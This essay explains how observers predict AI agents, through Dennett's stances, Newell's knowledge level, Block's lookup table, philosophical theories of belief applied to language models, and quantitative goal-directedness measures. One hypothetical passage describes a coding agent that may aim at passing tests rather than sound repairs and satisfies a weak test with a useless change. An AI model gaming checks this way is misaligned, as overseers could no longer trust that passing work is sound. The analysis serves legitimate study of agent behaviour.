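# Goals or mechanisms: which descriptions of an AI agent let observers predict what it will do

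## Three ways to predict a system

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, for example by moving a chess piece, running a command or sending a message. The people who build, use and oversee such agents need to predict what the agents will do, and they describe them in different ways. One engineer may say that a program wants to finish its task, another that its training rewarded finished tasks, and a third may point to the computations inside it. All three can be describing the same behaviour, but they draw on different knowledge, and their predictions can differ when circumstances change.

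The usual names for these approaches come from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, set out three strategies for predicting a system and called them stances. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system from its parts and the laws they obey. The *design stance* means predicting it from what people built it to do, or from what training or natural selection has fitted it to do. To take the *intentional stance* is to treat the system as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires, and to expect whatever such an agent would choose. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term here for states that are about something, as a belief may be about the weather. It does not mean "on purpose".)

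People use all three stances every day. A cook who predicts what a hot burner will do to a forgotten pot takes the physical stance, as Dennett (1981) remarked in *True Believers*. Anyone who sets an alarm clock takes the design stance, without knowing or caring whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. People take the intentional stance toward one another out of habit and hardly notice they are doing it.

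### One chess program, three predictions

Dennett's main example was a computer that plays chess, and an opponent who wants to know its next move.

To predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, the opponent would need to know its complete physical state and the relevant laws of nature. The opponent would then trace the energy of the keystrokes through the hardware until type struck paper and printed the reply. Dennett thought this would be pointless but possible in principle. In practice, an observer cannot measure and compute so many variables. People do take the physical stance toward a computer when it has broken down and the cause is simple, for instance when nobody has plugged it in. Neither of the other stances can predict a malfunction, because both assume that the machine works.

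In the design stance, an observer who has the program predicts the machine's reply to any move by following the program's instructions step by step, ignoring the hardware. Treating larger units as the basic parts, such as routines that propose strategies and routines that test their consequences, reduces the work further. Every such prediction assumes that each part does its job, so it fails if a component burns out and can fail in conditions the designer never planned for. Dennett observed, for example, that predicting an alarm clock full of liquid helium requires going back to physics. He also judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

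Dennett later gave a procedure for using the intentional stance. The observer treats the machine as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those desires. In chess, the beliefs cover the position on the board and perhaps the opponent's habits. The desires range from checkmate to lesser goals such as winning pieces and guarding the king. The observer can do this without knowing the machine's code or circuits, but must be able to find good chess moves.

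The gain can be large even when no single move stands out. A typical position offers many legal moves, and Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Suppose there are 36 legal moves and the program always plays one of six sensible ones. A random guess among those six will be right one time in six on average, compared with one time in 36 for a random guess among all the legal moves.

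This method can fail if the opponent misjudges what information the program has or is too weak a player to find the best move. It can also fail if the position has no best move. Because the method assumes that the program is well designed, it gives the opponent no way to foresee a blunder caused by a design flaw.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance when playing against the program, the design stance when rewriting it and the physical stance when repairing it. He held that whether the program really has beliefs makes no difference to the calculation used to predict what it will do. The intentional stance is useful when the other two are impractical and there is some reason to expect good design. Dennett imagined an explorer on a distant planet full of unfamiliar moving things. If natural selection has shaped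 them, the explorer can expect them to respond sensibly to the more common events in their environment, and can begin to ascribe goals and information to them on that basis. Training does something similar to an AI system. But both processes give grounds to expect sensible responses only to the sorts of events that shaped the system, so success with the intentional stance in one setting does not guarantee success in another.

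### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived at much the same division by starting from the levels at which engineers describe a computer: devices, circuits, logic and, above these, the program. In *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he called the program level the *symbol level*. A description at that level lists data structures and the processes that work on them. Newell proposed another level directly above it, the *knowledge level*, at which a system is an agent with a body of knowledge, some goals and a set of possible actions. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs the agent's behaviour: an agent that knows an action will bring about one of its goals selects that action.

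An observer can predict an agent from its goals while knowing very little about its internal workings. The agent's knowledge is about an environment that the observer can largely see too, and its goals are stable enough to infer from past behaviour. The observer then works out what they themselves would do with those goals in that environment.

Newell acknowledged that the knowledge level leaves out the limits of memory and the time that thinking takes. It is good for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but bad for predicting whether they remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He called it radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour have no description at this level. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a lovely rival. Her lover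 will open whichever door she indicates, and will either die or marry the rival. An observer who knew everything she knows and wants still could not predict which door she will indicate, but could explain either choice afterwards. Newell thought that pure descriptions often do worse than mixed ones, which start with a knowledge-level description and add a few facts about processing, such as that people forget and that they think less far ahead under stress.

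He also repeated an idea from his work with Herbert Simon, that as a system adapts to its task, its behaviour comes to depend on the task alone and no longer reveals its inner structure. For example, two chess programs that work very differently will both take an undefended queen. An observer therefore learns least about a mechanism from the cases it handles well, and systems that behave alike on familiar tasks may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

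Newell saw Dennett's intentional stance as an attempt to characterise the same class of systems. But Newell claimed that the levels exist in the machine, whereas Dennett, as Newell read him, ascribed them to the observer.

### What a language-model agent is

Many current AI agents run on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network is a very long calculation whose constants, the *weights*, can number in the billions or more. Developers set the weights in stages. In *pretraining*, a procedure runs a huge body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To predict text of every kind, the network has to learn grammar, many facts and the styles of many kinds of writer. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes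 afterwards, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a faulty program. A grader, which may be an automatic test, a person or another model, gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

On its own, the model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with ordinary software. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a file. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop repeats until the task ends.

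The builders know a great deal about the training. They wrote the procedure, gathered the text and chose the grader, but nobody wrote the weights. Anyone who has the weights can print them all, but they are unlabelled, each one takes part in many different computations, and a piece of information is usually spread over many of them. Running the model uses the weights to calculate the exact probabilities for any given text, so something close to the labour that Dennett called pointless is now routine. The result holds only for that text, which the observer must already have.

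Dennett's design stance combines knowledge of what a system is for with knowledge of the steps it follows. The designers of a hand-written chess program had both, but the builders of a language model know what they trained it for and not the steps it follows. Researchers who try to recover those steps are looking for a *mechanistic description*, an account of the internal states and computations that produce the behaviour. This account is closer to Newell's symbol level than to physics.

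Confusion arises when people switch from one stance to another without noticing. An online essay, *Making the “stance” explicit*, gives the example of the remark that GPT is "just a text predictor". The remark correctly describes what the original model was built to do, but "just" adds an unargued claim that no other description is useful. A second example, which the essay takes from the AI researcher Alex Turner, is that reinforcement learning selects for policies that earn high reward, but it does not follow that the resulting agent has reward as its goal, or has any goal. The essay also reports little benefit from ascribing goals to models fresh from pretraining, but a lot from ascribing beliefs to them. This fits poorly with Dennett's method, in which observers must work out beliefs and desires together.

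### Policy, utility function, world model, distribution shift

An agent's *policy* gives the probability π(a | o) that the agent takes action a after observation o. For a language-model agent, the observation is all the text so far, and the policy is usually random because the software samples each token from the model's probabilities. A policy describes everything the agent would do, without referring to goals.

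A *utility function* assigns each outcome x a number u(x) for how much the observer thinks the agent wants it. In chess, a win might count 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If P(x | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome x, the observer predicts the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(x | a) × u(x) over all outcomes. A risky attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, so the observer predicts it over a certain draw, which has 0.5. Newell cautioned that an observer can posit preferences so detailed, covering every combination of circumstances, that they determine each action directly. Such preferences fit the behaviour only because they copy the policy, and they no longer connect an action with a goal through what the agent knows.

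The probabilities P(x | a) come from the *world model*, the picture of causes and effects that an agent's choices appear to rely on. Newell mentions a chess program that cannot avoid a draw because it lacks the rule about repetition of positions. The program's goal is to win, and the missing rule is a gap in its world model, but a spectator might think that a draw satisfies its goal.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations where an observer has watched an agent and those where the observer must predict what it will do. The alarm clock in liquid helium is an extreme case. A more ordinary case is a coding agent that has worked only on practice projects and now has access to a company's live systems.

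### Judging a description

Descriptions of an agent can be compared on three criteria: their predictive accuracy in familiar situations, their accuracy under distribution shift, and their transparency, meaning what they let an observer check.

A description of an agent can have some of the qualities that make it useful for prediction and lack others. A table of everything an agent has done so far is accurate about those occasions but useless for new ones. The full list of weights remains valid under any shift in conditions, but it contains almost no statements that a person could check. The claim "it wants to win" is easy to understand but harder to test than it looks. Dennett noticed that when a prediction about somebody fails, people first revise what they suppose the person knew or wanted, and only later question the person's rationality. This leaves so much room for revision that a *goal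 attribution*, an observer's claim that a system acts to bring about a certain outcome, can survive almost any behaviour. It becomes testable when the observer states the system's supposed goal and beliefs before the behaviour occurs.

Explaining an action also takes more than predicting it correctly. An explanation has to identify what the action depended on, so that one could tell what would have happened under different conditions. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in his lecture room, which he imagined believing that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. The prediction is correct but explains nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit.

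A less obvious case comes from notes on a chess game by a program named CHESS 4.9, printed in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Newell's address. The program passed up a chance to win a pawn. The commentator, who was talking an audience through the game, assumed it must have a reason, looked for one, and found a bishop move that seemed to win everything. The program played that move next. It had calculated a lead of only seven tenths of a pawn, as the commentator later learned. The commentator saw a far greater advantage because White's pieces could not reach their exposed king in time to defend it, but thought it too much to expect the program to understand this.

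## Whether a useful goal attribution has to be true

The commentator on CHESS 4.9 predicted the program's move correctly while crediting it with more foresight than it had. An attribution can therefore be useful even if it is partly wrong about what happens inside the system. Philosophers disagree about what this means for talk of beliefs and goals. *Instrumentalists* treat such talk as a tool that must predict well but need not be true. *Representationalists* think it is true only of systems with internal states that stand for things in the world and cause behaviour. Dennett's position, a form of *interpretationism*, lies between them. He held that the attributions can be literally true and that their predictive success makes them true.

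### Dennett's argument

Dennett began with two pictures of belief. In one, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus. The answer is a fact about the inside of the body, and observers can only guess at it until they look. In the other, it is like asking whether someone has talent, where the answer depends partly on what the questioner cares about. He thought both pictures were half right, and his argument for combining them has three premises:

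1. The intentional stance predicts some systems reliably, and far more cheaply than any other method.
2. It works by exploiting a pattern in their behaviour that is objectively there, and that an observer who never took the stance would miss.
3. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable in this way.

If all this is right, a system really has whatever beliefs and desires appear in the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour.

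The evidence for reliable prediction comes mostly from ordinary life. Dennett imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nobody has ever seen this happen, yet anyone can predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and suspend the secretary, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters about the coverage. No practical extension of physics or biology could produce these predictions. An observer can chain them together because they are coarse, leaving out details such as the president's exact words.

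The method also works a little in cases where few people would take it literally. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett thought such cases differed from real believers only in degree, though by a very large degree. He called a system a believer only if the method could predict its behavior reliably and in a great many respects.

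### Whether the pattern is objective

Perhaps observers need the stance only because they cannot do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this worry by imagining Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. These Martians track every particle and can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index days ahead without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. If the Martians don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, then people might count as having them only to less capable observers.

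Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move on the telephone and how his vocal cords vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

He added a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch a woman talking on the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, and the human's success would look like magic to it.

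Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a more exact test. Dennett printed six grids of 900 dots, with stripes of ten black dots and ten white dots along every row. He added random noise to each, from very little in one grid to enough in another to hide the stripes completely. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer for each dot. If the grid has a pattern, a shorter message can give the rule for the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

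The saving depends on how much noise there is. If noise has flipped a fraction q of the dots at random, then by information theory the shortest possible list of exceptions takes about 900 × H(q) bits on average, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). That is about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred has flipped, and about 730 if one in four has, which is still a saving. If half have flipped, the list takes the full 900 bits, and knowing the rule no longer helps. By this test Dennett's noisiest grid contains no pattern, even though the same program printed it.

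Treating something as an agent can compress its behaviour in the same way. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off at each tick of a clock. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Mathematicians have proved that some enormous arrangement of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, which could then play chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict what came next without error, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Another observer, who knew that the arrangement was playing chess and which shapes stood for which moves, could look for White's best move instead. That prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or stray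 debris might break the machine, but it would take far less work.

These examples make a good case that the pattern is objective, but they do not show that a system has only one such pattern. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her behavior much better than chance, and they usually agree, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concluded that there may be no further fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison understated the disagreement,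 because Brown and Jones predict different events. Two equally good accounts of an AI agent could likewise lead to different predictions about the action its overseers most need to foresee.

### Block's lookup table

The claim that there is nothing more to belief than predictability makes belief a matter of behaviour. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked a similar claim about intelligence, that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This is an improved version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

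Block described a machine that would have this capacity. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The list is finite because there are only so many things a person can type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, and so on.

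An observer could predict this machine by asking what Aunt Bertha would believe and want to say. But Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays is the programmers'. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Spectators may think him a genius until they learn how he does it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called *psychologism*. He ruled out only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, and would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like people but processed information differently.

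If the example succeeds as an argument about intelligence, it also counts against Dennett's view of belief. The pattern in the machine's replies is real, and an observer can use it, but the beliefs behind it seem to belong to the people who wrote the list.

Such a machine would be too large to build. Block calculated that 100 exchanged sentences, each chosen from perhaps 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the size doesn't matter, because a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every logically possible machine, including those that could never exist. That is a fair argument against a definition of intelligence, which is what Dennett offered.

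A machine's size matters much more when the question is what its behaviour is evidence of. Dennett pointed out that modest increases in what a system must cope with tend to multiply its internal complexity, so brute-force designs soon outgrow any computer. A machine of ordinary size that copes with a great variety of situations must therefore have some economical way of organising what it knows. It could still rely partly on a lookup table, as a model does when it has memorised the answers to familiar test questions. An observer can check for this by asking questions that the table could not contain. Block's machine, built for a one-hour test, has no replies stored for anything after the first hour. Programmers could make the list longer, but it would still end somewhere, and the machine's behaviour up to that point would not reveal that it was about to run out.

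### Internal states that cause behaviour

Representationalists can say directly what Block's machine lacks. The best known of them, Jerry Fodor, held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in something like an inner language, that cause behaviour. As Dennett describes the view, Fodor thinks the pattern people see in one another's behaviour is real only if the brain contains a purer form of it, which errors and accidents partly hide. This would explain why the intentional stance works. It would also mean that the answer to "does it really want this?" doesn't depend on anyone's skill at prediction.

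Dennett thought some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably turn out to be true of people, but he objected to treating it as obvious. Finding a pattern in behaviour does not establish that a matching pattern inside the head produces it, and that further claim needs its own evidence. To show how a pattern can appear without a matching one behind it, he made a second set of grids in a different way. He scattered black dots around five centres, which gave blurred bands, and then repeatedly placed a small window on the grid at random and turned all the dots in it to the majority colour. Stripes with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no instruction specified where an edge should go. Beliefs might look sharp-edged for a similar reason. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that untidy processes in the brain seem definite because people express them in words, which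 are separate units.

Dennett also rejected the idea that beliefs without matching brain structures would have no effects. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to them alters the size of the crowd much more than changing the colour of the letters. On his account, anyone who finds a pattern that supports such predictions has found a cause.

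### Why the pattern should continue

Another objection is that, even if the intentional stance has worked well so far, we need a reason to expect it to keep working. This matters especially for arguments about AI risk, which often involve predicting that a system will do something disastrous that no system has done before, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If calling the system an agent means only that we can predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance, then the evidence for calling it one comes from situations in which no disaster occurred. That evidence does not show that the same interpretation will still be accurate when it predicts disaster.

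A coding agent might repair hundreds of programs, stopping each time when a set of automatic tests passed. If the tests passed only when the repair was sound, "it wants to fix the program" and "it wants the tests to pass" would fit this record equally well. They would predict different behavior on the first job with a badly written test that a useless change can satisfy. "It repeats the kinds of edits that worked in training" may fit the record too, but it doesn't clearly predict what the agent would do on that job.

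Defenders of the stance can reply that it is not limited to situations already observed. They can count a system as wanting something only if that hypothesis keeps predicting its behaviour in new circumstances. This seems right as an account of what the attribution means, and it means interpretationists need not settle for summarising the past. But observers cannot tell in advance, from the record alone, whether an attribution meets this requirement. To build an interpretation that will generalise, they have to match the causes of the behaviour fairly closely, and that takes further assumptions. These might come from how training shapes such systems, how similar systems behave, a mathematical proof about a class of agents, or the system's internal mechanisms.

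Dennett distinguished two ways of explaining why the intentional stance works. One is that evolution or an engineer designed the system to do what it ought to do. The other describes how the machinery achieves this, and he admitted that nobody could yet give such an explanation for human beings. The explanation from design holds only for the kinds of situation that shaped the system, so an observer who needs to predict behaviour in other situations has to learn something about the machinery.

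### Hochstein's middle position

In *Minds, models and mechanisms*, the philosopher Eric Hochstein (2012) accepted that descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires give little information about a system's machinery, but argued that science needs them anyway. He distinguished two kinds of scientific model. A *mechanistic model* explains something by identifying the parts that produce it, how they fit together and how they interact. A *phenomenological model* describes and predicts behaviour without identifying the parts that produce it. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre are a phenomenological model. They predict the electrical behaviour of many kinds of neurons in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained that behaviour.

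Hochstein classed intentional psychology, the practice of interpreting behaviour through beliefs and desires, as a phenomenological model. People use it successfully while knowing almost nothing about brains, so its success does not support any particular account of what brains contain. It predicts from standards of rationality, much as a statistical model predicts from probabilities. It also explains behaviour, up to a point. Someone who says that a dog barked at a shadow because it took the shadow for an animal can say something about what the dog would have done without that belief. They cannot say how the dog formed the belief or what would make it lose it.

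Hochstein used this classification to answer three critics. Churchland had objected that intentional psychology cannot explain sleep, memory, learning or mental illness. Hochstein replied that those explanations should come from mechanistic models. Stephen Stich had objected that intentional psychology fails for people in very unfamiliar societies, and Hochstein replied that phenomenological models often work only within a limited range. W. V. Quine thought that intentional psychology involved too much interpretation for objective science. Hochstein replied that statistical models also leave out physical details and require some interpretation.

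He also argued that better mechanistic models would not make intentional ones unnecessary. Treating water as a collection of molecules is useful for studying diffusion, but an engineer who wants to predict its flow through a pipe does better to treat it as a continuous fluid. Knowing a system's parts often reveals little about the environments it will have to work in, whereas intentional models describe how whole systems respond to their environments. Intentional models can also help researchers find the mechanism. Hochstein cites the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how vision research stagnated in the 1960s and 1970s until researchers began to ask what information the neurons carried, for instance about the edges of objects.

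The case from vision is weaker support than it looks, because describing a neuron as carrying information about an edge is quite different from describing a whole animal as wanting something, and the first kind of description can succeed even if the second doesn't. The comparison with water is better support, but engineers can rely on the fluid model partly because they know from molecular physics roughly where it stops working. Hochstein quotes the philosopher Carl Craver making a similar point, that a fuller explanation shows why the regularities hold and so when they might fail. Hochstein's answer to Stich therefore concedes the point about new situations, since a goal attribution may be an excellent model within its range but contains no information about where that range ends.

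### What would count as evidence in a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the philosophical theories of belief and desire to language models. Nearly all of these theories involve both internal representations and dispositions to act, so the paper examines each separately.

They collect five conditions for representations from different theories. An internal state should carry information about what it represents, mirror its structure, affect what the system does and take part in recognisable reasoning. It should also owe its role to a selection process, and they argue that training qualifies because it keeps whatever reduces the model's errors.

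Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone shows only that the information is present, since a powerful enough probe might have worked out the board from a record of the moves even if the model never did. The researchers therefore altered the internal activity to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. A representationalist wants this kind of evidence, which watching the model play could not provide. Later work suggests, however, that the model may get from the board to its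 moves through thousands of separate rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that this would make its behaviour less like that of a mind with a few principles and a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have goals. In their view, that depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for the pursuit of goals to be the best explanation of them. Behaviour in games suggests that they may be, but does not settle the question. The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* also makes a stronger case for beliefs, which it traces to the training text, than for desires, which models express under certain prompts. A desire that comes and goes with the wording of a prompt does little to help an observer predict what a model will do. Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have beliefs and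 desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Their argument does not start from theories of representation, and Goldstein and Levinstein contrast it with their own approach.

Anyone who denies that models have such states needs another explanation of what models write. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models are cultural technologies like photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They defend it up to a point, arguing that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. They see a difficulty with novel reference, as when a model makes up a name for a new thing. No earlier writer used that name for that thing, so the model has no earlier use to pass on. An intention to refer to the thing would explain the case,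 but a model that works like a photocopier would have no intentions.

The theories call for different evidence that the imagined coding agent wants the tests to pass. An interpretationist would look for a long run of advance predictions, across many kinds of job, in which this hypothesis did better than its rivals. A representationalist would look for an internal state that represents passing tests, perhaps by the sort of decoding that the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed, and would want to see the agent act differently when researchers altered that state. Someone persuaded by Block would want to know enough about the process to rule out stored responses. On Hochstein's view, an engineer could use the attribution as soon as it predicted well, but would need to study the mechanism to find out where those predictions might fail.

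These kinds of evidence can conflict. If the agent pursued passing tests in every setting anyone tried, but researchers never found a matching internal state, Dennett would say it wants the tests to pass and Fodor would say it does not. If researchers did find such a state, but it guided the agent's actions on only a few kinds of job, Fodor could still call it a desire, though an observer who used it to predict the agent's actions on other jobs would usually be wrong.

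## Testing by numbers whether a goal explains behaviour

Interpretationists ask whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than rival descriptions do, and several research groups have turned this test into a calculation. The observer works out how probable each possible action is under each description, then watches the system and checks which description gave the highest probability to the actions the system took. Most of these tests use small artificial worlds where the observer knows the map and can list the possible goals, but researchers have also begun to test language models.

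### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) aim to use only a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent. They compare describing the system as a *device*, by how it maps inputs to outputs ("if there is a wall in front, turn right"), with describing it as an *agent*, by what it optimises ("it takes the shortest route to the red balloon").

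Any system can be described as a device, by its mechanism, or as an agent, by its goal, but one description may be much simpler than the other. For a thermostat, they are about equally simple: "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting". A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device, because an observer who said it wanted to reach the ground would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent. It can play well without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

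Orseau and colleagues present the device as a formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance, and they leave out the design stance. But the device is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, whereas the physical stance requires a description of a system's parts and the physical laws they follow.

If the observer starts out thinking the two descriptions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

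The test uses a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter moves a yellow triangle up, down, left or right. The device description can use only the triangle's last move and what lies in the next cell in that direction. With four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations. A fixed rule assigns one move to each situation, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or nearly 300 trillion. The calculation averages over rules of this kind, including ones with some randomness, so its predictions in effect adapt to the rule as the triangle moves. In a new situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all n earlier visits to a situation, the probability that it will repeat that move is (n + 1)/(n + 4).

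The agent description covers four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weight. For each goal, a program works out the best moves from every cell. Under this description, the triangle makes a best move except for occasional errors, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates. Suppose a path has 19 steps, each with only one best move, and the triangle always makes it. The path has a probability of 1/20 under the right goal, or 1/80 after multiplying by that goal's weight of 1/4. Picking moves at random would produce the same path about once in 275 billion tries.

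The scores below are negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigned to the actual moves, with the sign reversed, so a lower score is better. If one description scores 1 lower than another, it assigned the actual moves about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path of the triangle | Score as device | Score as agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
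| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Change of goal on the way, switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| The same path, switching not allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | about a trillion to 1 for device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The device description predicts the straight run fairly well, because the rule "keep going the same way" accounts for much of it. The route to the blue balloon is much stronger evidence of a goal, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. That balloon is hard to reach, and a triangle following simple reactions would be unlikely to end up there.

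In the third run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. No single goal explains this path, so describing the triangle as a device fits better than describing it as an agent with a fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A switch at step 20 lowers the probability of the path by a factor of about 84, which keeps the observer from explaining every turn with a new goal. Even so, the path was far more probable under this description than under the device description. Adding an assumption about how agents behave reversed the result, so the test can only assess a goal together with a theory of how agents pursue goals.

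The random run shows a different limitation. The formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but guessing that all four moves were equally likely every time would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description's score. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates it is given, so a high probability doesn't mean that a description predicts well. An observer should therefore look at the scores as well as the odds.

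### What the observer brings to the comparison

The equal starting odds are a choice. An observer who instead started out thinking that only one in a thousand such triangles was an agent would consider the two descriptions about equally likely after the straight run.

The result also depends on how many goals the observer considers. If the observer had given equal weight to a million goals instead of four, and none of the extra ones fitted the path, the straight run's score as an agent would rise from 11.31 to about 23.7. The odds would then favour a device by about 265 to 1. An observer can therefore learn a lot from a short path if they can name a few plausible goals beforehand, but has to watch for longer if they have no idea what the goal might be.

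Computing power becomes relevant when Orseau and colleagues extend the method beyond the grid. In principle, an observer could treat every possible computer program as a device, giving a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Some of these programs are planners, which take a goal and work out the best actions, so any agent can also be described as a device that contains a planner. Including the planner makes the description longer, but only by a fixed amount however long the behaviour goes on, so the scores of the two descriptions never differ by much.

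One remedy is a *speed prior*, which also counts the time a program takes to run. Planning is slow, so devices that contain planners receive a larger penalty. The agent description is still not penalised for planning time, however, so almost everything may now look like an agent. One proposed way to compensate is to double the penalty for the length of the goal's description. Another possible prior depends on the observer's own computing power and background knowledge.

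This makes the dispute about Nozick's Martians more precise. Describing people as agents helps observers with limited time a great deal, but observers with unlimited computing power lose little by describing them as devices. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer and call it a subjective probability. It is not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the list of goals, the list of rules and the starting odds will calculate the same number.

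### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a choice between two categories. They define a system's *goal-directedness* with respect to a utility function as how well the hypothesis that the system is optimising that function predicts its behaviour.

A utility function by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do, and a system may pursue a goal badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that any policy could achieve. For each level they take the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random policy that does exactly that well. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its degree of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

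π′(a | o) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a after observing o),

where β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy picks actions at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts the system, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(a | o) − log(1/n))].

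Here n is the number of actions available, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

1. A policy with parameter β goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, so that policy predicts the mouse best.
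2. The average log probability that it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
3. A random guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

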